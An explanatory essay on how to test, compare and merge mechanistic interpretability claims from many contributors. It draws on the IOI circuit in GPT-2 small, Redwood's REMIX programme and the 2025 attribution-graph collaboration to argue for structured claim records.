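# Standards of evidence for checking and merging mechanistic claims from many contributors

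## Mechanistic claims and why many contributors need shared tests

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute and how those computations produce the network's behaviour. Engineers design the process that trains a language model, but the training sets the numbers inside it, and nobody writes down what they are for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. The first two steps yield a mechanistic claim, which is a statement that named parts of the network compute something specific and thereby produce a behaviour. Testing such a claim is hard even for one research group. When claims come from many contributors, whether individuals, teams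 or AI agents, someone also has to decide which claims to believe and how they fit together.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. At each token position, a transformer keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back.

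Two kinds of component update the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives a weight to each position up to its own ("attending" to those with high weights) and adds a transformed copy of what is there to the stream at its own position. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer transforms the vector at each position separately. If x is the stream entering a layer with twelve heads, the heads turn it into x + h₁(x) + … + h₁₂(x). After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out notation for this additive description that later circuit studies borrowed.

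A component is any part of the network that a claim can name, such as a head, an MLP layer or a feature that a separate algorithm has learned to pick out of the network's activations (the numbers its parts output on a given input). *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the word mainly for neurons and attention heads, and notes that this is imprecise. Sharkey and colleagues point out that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, so "this head does X" is usually safe to say only about one behaviour on one kind of input. A circuit is a subset of components, and the connections between them, that someone claims is responsible for a particular behaviour.

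### Ablation and activation patching

The bluntest way to test whether a component matters is ablation, which replaces the component's activation with something uninformative and measures how the output changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on another input. Zero is arbitrary, and later layers may depend on the component's usual output as a constant, so zeroing can damage the model for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that averages and resampled activations delete only the information that varies across inputs. For example, a head might always output a name, with the particular name depending on the input. Replacing its activation with the average removes the name's identity, but later layers still receive the usual signal that a name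 is present.

Activation patching, described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), is more selective. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on one of them and saves its activations. They then run the model on the other prompt, overwriting a chosen component's activation with its saved value, and measure how much the output changes.

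Suppose the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", but in a corrupted version where Mary does the giving, it is "John". A researcher measures the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In this example, with invented numbers, the difference is +3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, a gap of 7. The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt again but overwrites one attention head's output with its output from the clean run. If this patch raises the difference from −3.5 to −2.1, it closes 1.4 / 7 = 20% of the gap.

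The direction of patching changes what the experiment tests. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda, who use these terms, show with toy circuits that the two tests can disagree. If a behaviour needs both A and B, breaking either one ruins it, but restoring A alone does nothing. If either component is enough, restoring A works, but breaking it has no effect because B still produces the behaviour. Two contributors who patch the same head in different directions can therefore reach opposite conclusions, even if both ran their experiments correctly.

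The corrupted prompt also limits which components patching can identify. Both prompts above call for a name, so a component that only detects that a name should come next behaves the same on both, and patching it doesn't reveal its role.

### The indirect object identification circuit

The standard worked example in this field is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In IOI, the model completes the Mary and John sentence with "Mary", the person who receives the drink. The researchers generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average.

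A simple procedure solves the task: find all the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads, in seven groups, carry out this procedure. In the labels below, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Group | Where it acts | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | The token after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" onto the token that follows it |
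| Duplicate Token Heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction Heads | The second "John" | Produce the same duplicate signal by another route, using what the Previous Token Heads wrote |
| S-Inhibition Heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | The last token, "to" | Attend to the second "John" and turn the Name Movers' attention away from that name |
| Name Mover Heads (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | The last token | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
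| Negative Name Mover Heads (10.7, 11.10) | The last token | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads (eight heads) | The last token | Copy the name when researchers disable the regular Name Movers |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, using a form of patching that changes only the path from one component to another, and then for the heads that feed those. To their surprise, disabling all three Name Movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. This is the "either A or B" case from the toy circuits, in a real model. A contributor who tested the Name Movers by ablation alone could have concluded that they hardly matter.

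The claim covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLP layers in their main experiments, and in a side test the model failed the task when they disabled every MLP layer after the first. Their own scores for the circuit were good on average but poor on the hardest test. Even so, IOI is still a common reference point for other work, partly because the answer is a single token and partly because the heads involved are already well documented.

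### From one team to hundreds of contributors

Informal judgement worked reasonably well for the group that found the IOI circuit, because they knew which checks they had run and which they had skipped. They wrote down some of the omissions. For example, they had not had time to examine whether the weights of the Duplicate Token Heads really copy information about position. Close colleagues would therefore have known that "Duplicate Token Head" was a provisional label, but a reader elsewhere who finds it in a list of heads can't tell that from the list.

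Labels can be unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) re-examined an attention head in another small model, Pythia-160M, that a published study had described as attending to the previous token. On 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. That rate is far above chance but far too low to justify the label without qualification. A reviewer would want to know which inputs the original description was based on.

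However, having an experienced reviewer check each claim takes a lot of time. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where the IOI team worked, describes the usual practice, in which a researcher has to understand both the proposed explanation and the phenomenon deeply and then use personal judgement to assess the result. Redwood Research saw this as an obstacle to working with larger models and larger teams. If, hypothetically, 300 contributors each submitted one claim a week and each claim took a reviewer one day, the effort would need 60 full-time reviewers, all skilled enough to do the research themselves. AI agents that explain circuits would increase the number of submissions further.

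Careful reading does not always catch these problems either. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes a case in which two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. Both looked credible. Only a third study established that each was partly right and that their experimental methods had made them impossible to compare. Reviewers who judge one paper at a time will have difficulty noticing such a problem because it concerns how two papers relate to each other.

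### What a shared standard has to provide

People who call for "standards" in this field often mean several things at once. It helps to separate three demands, because a test can meet one and fail the others.

One requirement is that a stranger can run the test. The IOI work's check on the Name Movers is a good example. It tested the claim that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the matrix that determines what the head writes, converted the result to logits and checked whether the name was among the top five. All three Name Movers passed on more than 95% of samples, while an average head passed on fewer than 20%. Anyone with the model's weights can repeat this without asking the original team what they meant, and the average head's score shows what a failure looks like.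 A description such as "this head seems to track the subject" doesn't specify a test that others can run.

Results from different contributors also need to be comparable. Published figures differ even on how well GPT-2 small performs IOI. Wang and colleagues report 99.3%, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% and treats roughly 80% as the expected figure. The gap probably comes from scoring. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the model ranked "Mary" above "John", and a stricter count that required "Mary" to rank above every other token in the vocabulary would give a lower number for the same model. The prompts may differ too. Both figures may be correct, but putting them in the same column of a shared list would mislead readers.

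The choice of measure can also distort comparisons between components. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so a head that looks trivial in one contributor's experiment can look decisive in another's. Mueller and colleagues found that most interpretability studies devise their own evaluations. Two years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still described the field's metrics as incompatible, and *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argued that evidence for circuits can change when researchers make different but defensible analysis choices.

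The remaining requirement is that accepted claims can be combined, which comparable scores do not guarantee. Haklay and colleagues list the GPT-2 small IOI circuit as 18 heads in six groups, while Wang and colleagues list 26 in seven. Leaving out the eight backup heads accounts for the difference exactly, which suggests that the two lists disagree only on whether a head that acts only after damage belongs in the circuit. A person can work this out quickly, but software merging two databases would report a conflict unless both entries stated the rule for including a head.

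Describing a component's role causes similar difficulty. Researchers first described induction heads as continuing repeated sequences, predicting "B" after "A B … A". In the IOI circuit, these heads instead help to signal where the first "John" was. One contributor could file such a head under sequence copying and another under duplicate detection. A merged record would need to include the behaviour and inputs for each entry to show that both can be true.

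Other sciences have written rules for part of this. Lan and colleagues cite MIAME, which sets the minimum biologists must report about a microarray experiment (one that measures the activity of many genes at once) so that others can interpret, reproduce and compare the results. Reporting rules like these let others check the results, but they don't ensure that anyone does.

The central question is whether tests can replace trust in the contributor. Redwood Research hoped for something like property-based testing in software, where a program automatically generates many inputs and checks that the code behaves as promised on all of them. With an equivalent for interpretability, it would matter little whether a claim came from a famous laboratory, a student or an AI agent. But Redwood Research also warned that a false or incomplete hypothesis can pass its test, and Lan and colleagues, who want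 automated systems to trace and assess claims at scale, would still have humans verify the output. If an expert must still decide whether the test was the right one for every accepted claim, new contributors mostly add to the review queue, and progress is limited by how fast a few experts can review claims.

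## What earlier collaborative circuit projects showed

Large or scattered groups of researchers have already tried to explain neural networks. Three of these efforts differed in how they decided which claims to accept. The Circuits thread in the journal Distill left the decision to readers. Redwood Research's REMIX programme planned to have every group run the same test. A 2025 collaboration between five organisations shared its software but set no common test for the claims people made with it.

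### The Distill Circuits thread

In March 2020, a group led by Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, opened the Circuits thread in Distill, an online machine-learning journal. The group published a series of short linked articles and invited other researchers to contribute articles and critical comments. Most of the work concerned InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, so contributors were at least studying the same model.

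The best-known claim in the thread is that certain neurons in this network detect curves. The researchers generated images that excited these neurons strongly, looked at photographs that did the same, and drew artificial curves at different angles to see which neurons responded. They also examined the weights connecting these neurons to earlier ones. Finally, they set weights by hand according to their account of the mechanism, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. This evidence is unusually thorough, and Redwood Research later called its own study of the IOI circuit much less comprehensive than the thread's account of curves.

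However, the thread had no common quantitative test. A contributor describing a different neuron had a good example to imitate but no rule for how much of that evidence was enough, so readers had to judge each article for themselves. That was probably easier for a vision model than it would be for a language model, since anyone can see whether a picture contains a curve. OpenAI's public website, Microscope, also showed what individual neurons in several vision models respond to, so a sceptical reader could look up a neuron without asking its discoverer.

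### REMIX

Redwood Research tried to reduce this dependence on expert readers through REMIX (Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment), a month-long programme it first ran in the winter of 2022–23. The organisation believed that causal scrubbing had partly removed the obstacle to working with larger teams. This method resamples every activation that can vary freely under a hypothesis and checks whether the behaviour persists.

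Redwood Research expected to accept 30 to 50 people, according to its call for applicants, but its later page about the programme gives no final count. It did not ask for experience in interpretability. Participants did not need to bring research ideas, because Redwood staff would direct the work by default. Some participants would arrive early and lead teams.

The plan for the first week was mostly training by replication. Participants would learn Redwood's software for intervening on networks, then repeat its results on induction heads, on a small model that checks whether brackets balance, and on IOI. They would then split into small groups, most of which would study the same model (probably GPT-2 small), and spend part of their time criticising one another's findings. If there was demand, the organisers would build a wiki, modelled on Microscope, to cross-reference observations about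 parts of a model.

Redwood's standard for accepting claims was stricter than any in the Distill thread. Participants could explore with any technique, but Redwood planned to require causal scrubbing for all serious research submitted to internal review. A false hypothesis can still pass causal scrubbing, so Redwood expected it to make review much more efficient but not to replace reviewers.

It is hard to say how well this worked. Redwood Research's page about the programme describes its aims and methods but lists no results, and there appears to be no systematic account of what the groups found. To tell whether causal scrubbing saved reviewers any work, people outside the programme would need to know how many claims the groups submitted, how many failed the test, and how many passed but were still rejected by reviewers.

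The organisers' later comments are discouraging, but they are not a verdict on the participants, because the pessimism came at least partly from work that Redwood had done before the participants could have produced much. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, two of the researchers behind the programme, discuss their doubts. Shlegeris recalls that Redwood had applied causal scrubbing to various explanations people had proposed over the years, and that the scores were unimpressive even for explanations his team had thought were good. Greenblatt says that they were already much more pessimistic before REMIX began. Shlegeris's own doubts grew during a week's break in the programme in December 2022, when he walked around the empty classroom wondering whether the whole approach made sense.

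These low scores are still the best evidence from this period that a common test can add to expert judgement, because they gave experienced researchers a reason to reconsider explanations they had found convincing. But such a test won't necessarily help 40 newcomers produce strong explanations.

Part of the difficulty may have come from the behaviours themselves. In the programme's announcement, Shlegeris warned that Redwood had chosen its earlier examples because they looked easy to explain, which he called "streetlight interpretability". Greenblatt had meanwhile been working on the harder question of how small models with two to four layers decide whether the next word is "is" or "was". He split each model's computation into the separate effects of individual words, then of pairs of words, and so on. He found many small heuristics, with one effect partly cancelling another, and no simple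 way to write them down. The only obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics was to train another model.

Greenblatt points out that a researcher who intervenes on a mechanism and sees the expected change may claim that the model computes X by doing Y, when the experiment shows only that Y is part of how it computes X. If five groups each found a separate, real mechanism behind "is" and "was", and each accounted for 4% of the effect, all five reports could be correct, but a database that recorded them as the full explanation would still be missing 80% of the effect. Shlegeris and Greenblatt note that researchers often do not report what fraction of the effect their mechanism covers.

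Management is another possible cause of weak results. Thomas, Redwood's chief executive at the time, wrote that the organisation's research output was too low and attributed much of this to its structure and management practices. He was discussing Redwood as a whole, not REMIX specifically, but Redwood directed the REMIX participants' work. If REMIX produced little, the test, the choice of behaviours and the supervision could each have contributed, and the public record isn't detailed enough to separate their effects.

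Shlegeris, who led the work on causal scrubbing, has since said that Redwood should have acted more like biologists with the first microscope, taking straightforward measurements and reporting what they saw. He also thinks that, on balance, Redwood should have worked on something other than interpretability.

### The 2025 attribution-graph collaboration

The 2025 project grew out of research at Anthropic, which had published ten investigations of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model produced one output for one prompt. To draw it, researchers train a transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's MLP layers using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then calculate how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce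 appears in the graph as "error nodes", which have no interpretation.

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes how other groups took up the method. Its 18 authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the interpretability company Goodfire, the research group EleutherAI, and Decode, which runs the website Neuronpedia. Members of Anthropic's fellowship programme released an open library, circuit-tracer, which at first supported Gemma-2-2B and a Llama model with about one billion parameters, and later Qwen3-4B. EleutherAI wrote a separate library, and Goodfire built an internal version that it used on GPT-2.

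Having several codebases is useful because a programming error in one is unlikely to appear in all the others. But Anthropic spent significant time helping the other organisations understand and properly implement the method, according to *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025). That help probably prevented mistakes, but because of it we can't tell from the replications whether the written description alone would have been enough.

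#### What the groups replicated

Lindsey and colleagues report that the new implementations reproduced many of the original findings. The original work studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are not public, while the replications used much smaller open models. The groups therefore showed that the method gives sensible graphs on other models and that similar mechanisms appear in them, but they did not re-run the original experiments. They also found that the mechanisms in small models were often less interesting.

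One example uses the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", which Gemma-2-2B should complete with "Austin". In the graph, features for "Texas" become active first, followed by features that promote saying "Austin". The graph also shows shortcut paths from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass the "Texas" features.

Lin tested the two-step explanation on a nearly identical prompt by steering, which means turning features up or down while the model runs. Suppressing the group of "Texas" features changed the answer to Albany, the capital of New York. Suppressing the "capital" features made the model answer "Texas". Adding a California feature produced "Sacramento". Each intervention changed the answer as the explanation would predict, and Lin calls the results strong evidence but not proof. They don't measure how much the shortcut paths contribute, so a contributor who left the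 shortcuts out could report the same three successes.

#### Where the accounts differed

Goodfire used the method on a task that other researchers had already explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 should continue with a number above 11. Some of the features Goodfire found promoted larger numbers whatever the starting year. One was active only when the year ended in a number close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task.

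This account differs somewhat from the earlier one, mainly because some features respond to such a narrow range of inputs. Goodfire's researchers suspect that the narrowness comes from the transcoder, which is trained to use few features at a time. They suggest comparing graphs over many different years to get a more general view. Until someone does, the two accounts could be different descriptions of one mechanism, or one of them could be partly an artefact of the method.

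Addition raises a similar problem. Other researchers had presented evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of the same task instead show features that work like entries in a lookup table, each covering certain combinations of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues think that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into many separate features, because transcoder training preserves information but not geometry. An attribution graph also describes a single sum, such as 57 + 39, not a procedure for adding any two numbers. A claim based on one prompt may therefore seem to contradict a claim based on hundreds when the two concern different questions.

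#### A shared score for the tools

The collaboration did agree on a common metric, the replacement score, but it measures the quality of transcoders rather than explanations. Researchers calculate it by tracing influence backwards from the model's output through the graph until it reaches either input tokens or error nodes. The score is the fraction that reaches the input tokens. A score of 0.72 means 72% of the traced influence runs through features that someone could try to interpret, and the other 28% comes from parts the transcoder failed to capture.

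Four teams split the work of building and comparing eleven types of transcoder, which Lin believes would have taken a single team longer. For the main comparison, Lindsey and colleagues trained each type on 100 million tokens using GPT-2, kept the sizes roughly equal, and scored the results on the same 260 prompts. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers, generally beat per-layer transcoders, whose features write to only one. The same ranking held for Llama 3.2 1B. Outsiders can interpret the comparison because the teams used the same prompts, amount of training and scoring method for every type.

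The choice of score affected the conclusions. The teams tried fine-tuning one transcoder so that the predictions of a model using it would be closer to the original model's. KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between the two models' predictions, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, a clear improvement. But the replacement score dropped slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so the teams abandoned a change that a group judging by KL divergence would have kept.

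A high replacement score is also weak evidence that a particular explanation is right. Two people could use the same transcoder on the same prompt, group its features differently, and reach different explanations. Lindsey and colleagues list grouping features, identifying key pathways and checking circuits by intervention among the tasks that researchers might one day make more systematic or automate. For now, these steps depend heavily on the person doing them.

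#### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia gave the groups a common place to inspect one another's work. Anyone can generate an attribution graph on the website without setting up their own computing resources, and by August 2025 users had generated more than 7,000. Users can also steer features from the same page, so a reader who doubts an explanation can open the graph and try an intervention that its author did not report. Readers of the Distill thread could look up what a neuron responded to, but on Neuronpedia they can change a feature and see the effect on the output.

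The figure of 7,000 measures use of the site, not how many explanations people have tested, since a graph only supplies a hypothesis. At that time, the site limited prompts for Qwen3-4B to 64 tokens and did not yet offer steering for it, so visitors could view a claim about that model but could not test it there.

### What the projects shared and what they left to discussion

| | Distill Circuits thread | REMIX | 2025 collaboration |
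|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Linked articles, with invited contributions and comments | Small groups, directed by Redwood staff by default | Researchers at five organisations |
| Shared tools | Public images of what neurons respond to | Redwood's software for interventions | Open code, trained transcoders and Neuronpedia |
| Common test for a claim | None | Causal scrubbing, planned as a condition of internal review | None; the replacement score rates transcoders |
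| Public output | A series of articles | No systematic account | A joint report, software and thousands of graphs |
| Left to people's judgement | Whether different kinds of evidence add up | Which behaviours to study, and whether a claim that passed is right | How to group features, and whether a feature reflects the model or the transcoder |

Contributors can share tools without sharing a test for claims. REMIX had the strictest planned test, but the people using it would have had the same training, software and supervisors, so even a complete success would not have shown whether the test works between strangers. The 2025 collaboration made it much easier for strangers to examine a claim, but gave them no agreed way to accept or reject it. The MIB leaderboard, a separate project, does score circuits on common tasks.

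The experience of working in parallel was also mixed. Lin credits the 2025 collaboration with avoiding duplicate effort. Describing a later Redwood project on a different subject, Greenblatt thinks that many projects slow down because people wait for one another, and that a few people with full ownership often move faster. Shlegeris pointed out that the same project had also gained from parallel work. The two views are compatible if the benefit depends on how easily the work divides. Training eleven transcoders is easy to divide because each team can train its own and report one score, while explaining a single behaviour is harder to divide because one group's finding can change what another's means.

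None of this shows how well any of the acceptance rules worked. Suppose a project receives 40 claims and publishes 30. If later work overturns two of the 30, the rule was probably useful, but if it overturns 15, the rule let through as many false claims as true ones. The project would have published 30 claims in either case, so we can't judge the rule from the project's output alone.

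## Writing a claim so that someone else can test it

A project can count how many of its accepted claims turned out to be false only if each claim rules something out. "Head 9.9 is a name mover", a typical label from the IOI work, rules out very little on its own. A reader who wants to check it has to guess which model it concerns, which sentences it covers, and what behavior would show that the head is not a name mover.

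### What a claim record contains

A claim record is a written entry completed before anyone tests the claim. It includes the model and checkpoint (the exact saved set of weights), the behaviour, the input distribution, and the components with the role of each. It also includes the intervention, the metric, the result that would refute the claim, and the limits of the claim's scope.

If claims about negative heads in the IOI task omitted the model's name, a shared list would file two opposite effects under one label. The negative heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of "Mary", which hurts the model's performance. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a negative mover head in GPT-2 medium that lowers the logit of "John" instead, which helps.

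A claim needs to specify two sets of inputs, the sentences being tested and the sentences that supply replacement activations. Wang and colleagues took their replacement averages from sentences with three different names. Every ordinary IOI sentence repeats one name, so averages over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, and the ablation would have left part of the mechanism intact. A contributor who repeated the experiment with those averages could reach a different conclusion about the same head.

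The metric needs the same care. On the original IOI sentences, GPT-2 small almost always ranks "Mary" above "John" but gives "Mary" an average probability of only 49%.

Contributors seem most likely to leave out what result would refute their claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found no falsifiability test in any of them, though three included partial sensitivity checks. The ten were hand-picked and one person coded them, so this isn't an estimate for the field. A larger audit of 30 papers found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, but the coders saw only abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found such a section.

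### The query, explanation and error triple

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts much of this into mathematical form. It treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network, which should give the same answers as the network to a chosen set of questions. Three choices define the task:

- **μ**, a distribution over causal queries. A query is any well-defined question about the network, such as what it would output if a researcher fixed one head's activation at a given value. μ determines which queries count and how much.
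- **ℰ**, the class of admissible explanations, for example all circuits made of attention heads.
- **D**, a measure of how far the explanation's answer is from the network's.

The risk of an explanation e is its average error:

L(e) = 𝔼[ D( q(M), Sₑ(q) ) ], with q drawn from μ

Here M is the network together with the inputs that the claim covers. q(M) is the true answer to query q, which a researcher finds by running the network. Sₑ(q) is the answer that explanation e gives. D measures the gap between the two answers as a non-negative number, and 𝔼 averages that number over the queries. In practice, researchers estimate the risk from a finite sample of queries and inputs.

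Suppose an explanation predicts how patching each of four heads will change the logit difference, and its errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.9. If the four patches carry equal weight, the risk is 1.2 / 4 = 0.3. If the contributor leaves the last patch out of μ, the risk falls to 0.1, although the explanation is no better.

Familiar scores, such as probe accuracy, fit this form. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Its queries are observational because probing changes nothing inside the network. ℰ is the set of linear classifiers, and D can be 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The risk is then the error rate, so a probe with 87% accuracy has a risk of 0.13.

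For circuit faithfulness, ℰ is the set of possible circuits. The researcher ablates everything outside a candidate circuit, and D is the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the full model's. The risk is the average divergence over the chosen inputs. Probe scores and faithfulness scores both measure how well an explanation fits, but only faithfulness involves an intervention. A shared list that recorded each triple would show that the two scores measure different things and do not compete.

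It also helps to report the residual risk, the paper's term for the lowest risk that any member of ℰ achieves. If even the best circuit of attention heads predicts badly, the contributor may have picked the wrong kind of explanation rather than just the wrong heads.

The formalism sets no pass mark, so the record still needs to state what result would refute the claim. The paper acknowledges that a contributor can still choose a triple that favours their own explanation. The formalism only makes that choice visible, so that a reader can treat a short list of candidates as an assumption rather than a finding. A low risk also doesn't show that the explanation is the only one that fits.

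### Four kinds of claim

The paper also wants researchers to declare whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. The table applies these labels to head 9.9.

| Kind | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | On IOI sentences, 9.9 attends mostly to "Mary" | Attention weights from a stated sample |
| Predictive | It will do the same on sentences from new templates | The same measurement on those new sentences |
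| Causal | Changing 9.9's output lowers the logit of "Mary" | An intervention on the head and a measured effect |
| Mechanistic | 9.9 raises that logit by copying the name it attends to | Interventions on each proposed step, and checks on rival accounts |

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar ranking from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. Observations support claims about association, and interventions support claims about average effects. Counterfactual claims, about what would have happened on one particular input, need the strongest evidence.

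Researchers can test a counterfactual in a neural network by running the same prompt twice and changing one activation, but they also have to decide what else to hold fixed. The result can depend on whether other heads are frozen or allowed to change in response.

### Decoding information is not evidence of use

The most common mismatch between a claim and its evidence involves a probe. Suppose a probe on a middle layer predicts with high accuracy whether a model will refuse a request. Joshi and colleagues use this case to point out that refusal can be decodable from a layer that doesn't compute it. An earlier layer might have determined the refusal and left a trace that no later layer uses.

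Sometimes the information was there before the network did anything. For *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that Pythia-160M produces for their names. The input embeddings, which no transformer layer has processed yet, already explained about 45% of the variation. A contributor who probed only a late layer could credit the network with working out geography that came in with the words. (A comparison with randomised networks, which a later section covers, helps to separate the two.)

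To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change it and see how the output responds. If adding a "refusal" direction to the activations makes the model refuse more often, the direction can be used to control refusal. This doesn't show that the model normally refuses by this route, because the added direction may affect several concepts at once or trigger a shortcut.

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often the wording of a claim goes beyond its evidence. They had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 classify 186 claims from 50 papers, with some human checking. The wording of 53.5% of the claims allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported, or 47.0% if stock phrases such as "the circuit" are treated as harmless. About one claim in eight was worded two levels above its evidence, typically by describing a probing result as showing that a model "encodes"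 something. The study measures how readers might interpret a claim, not whether the finding is wrong, and the classifiers treated hedged claims ("may encode") as unhedged.

The disagreements between classifiers are more useful here than the overall rate of overstated claims. Seven language models given the same instructions all agreed on the strength of the method for 70% of claims, but on the strength of the wording for only 34%. The share of claims rated as overstated ranged from about a third to about two thirds, depending on the model. The study's own materials are also inconsistent about the word "encodes". The classification guide puts it at the highest level, while the checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association.

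If contributors declared what kind of claim they were making, software could more reliably check whether their method can support it. Otherwise someone has to infer the kind of claim from a verb like "encodes", and people will keep disagreeing because some use the word more loosely than others.

### A record for head 9.9

"Head 9.9 is a name mover" can mean that the head finds the recipient in an IOI sentence and outputs that name, or that it copies whichever name it attends to, right or wrong. Haklay and colleagues use the first meaning when they describe the Name Movers as "responsible for identifying and outputting the indirect object". Wang and colleagues proposed both that the heads attend to the correct name and that they copy whatever they attend to.

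The two readings need separate records. The thresholds below are invented, and a real project would have to justify its own.

| Entry | Recipient reading | Copying reading |
|---|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | GPT-2 small, released weights | GPT-2 small, released weights |
| Behaviour | Completing an IOI sentence with the recipient's name | Raising the logit of a name from earlier in the text |
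| Input distribution | Sentences from the 15 IOI templates | English text containing at least two single-token names |
| Component | Head 9.9 at the last token | Head 9.9 at any position after the names |
| Role | Attends to the recipient and writes that name | Writes whichever name it attends to |
| Intervention | Replace the head's direct effect on the logits with its effect on a matching sentence with three unrelated names | Force the head to attend to a name chosen at random |
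| Metric | Logit of the recipient minus logit of the giver | Gain in the chosen name's logit, compared with the other names |
| Refuting result | The difference falls by less than 5%, or the head attends more to the giver | The chosen name gains most in fewer than 90% of trials |
| Scope | No claim about other text or models | No claim about how the head selects a name, or what else it copies |

On IOI sentences, the Name Movers gave the recipient 59% of their attention on average, which supports the recipient reading. All three heads also passed the check on what they write. That result supports the copying reading, and the check doesn't require the IOI task.

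One experiment distinguishes the copying reading from the recipient reading. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the S-Inhibition Heads, which steer the Name Movers' attention, with their output on sentences where the giver and recipient had swapped roles. The Name Movers then attended to "John" and copied it, as the copying reading predicts, and the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16. On the recipient reading, either the heads failed or the intervention fell outside the claim's scope, and readers can't tell which unless the claim states that scope.

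The label also suggests that moving names is all the head does. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes a method that classifies heads from their weights alone. It confirmed that all three Name Movers copy names, but found that each also implements many other relations. This result is consistent with the copying record, whose scope allows for other functions, but it would contradict the claim "Head 9.9 is for moving names."

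Lin and Liu would also have contributors state the assumptions behind a causal claim and how the conclusion changes if they fail. For the IOI circuit they list three: that the circuit includes every relevant pathway, that patching does not activate parallel ones, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. They also write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the worry about parallel pathways. That seems unfair, since the team discovered the backup heads and designed a test around redundant circuits, but the original paper does not explicitly list its assumptions.

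Such a list would matter for head 9.9. The intervention in the recipient record keeps the other attention heads at their original activations, so the backup heads can't respond. It therefore measures what 9.9 normally contributes, not whether the model needs it. When the other heads were free to respond, the backup heads made up for nearly all of the loss. If two contributors didn't record which heads they froze, one could report a large effect and the other a negligible one, and readers couldn't tell that both were right.

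### Exploratory work

Fixed forms could stifle exploration. Wang and colleagues named the Name Movers only after looking at where the heads attended, and could not have filled in a role or a refuting result before then. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work because its purpose is to generate hypotheses, not test them. According to the paper, researchers need not write out the triple in every publication but should be able to state it if asked. Joshi and colleagues likewise say that their seven-item checklist should not discourage exploration or make publishing harder.

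The exemption is easier to apply to a single paper than to a shared effort, where other contributors may build on a note that its author meant as a hunch. A project could accept exploratory notes without a full record if it marked them as untested, and ask for the record only when someone wants others to rely on the claim. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors may fill in standard wording just to satisfy the form, so reviewers would still have to tell real assumptions from boilerplate.

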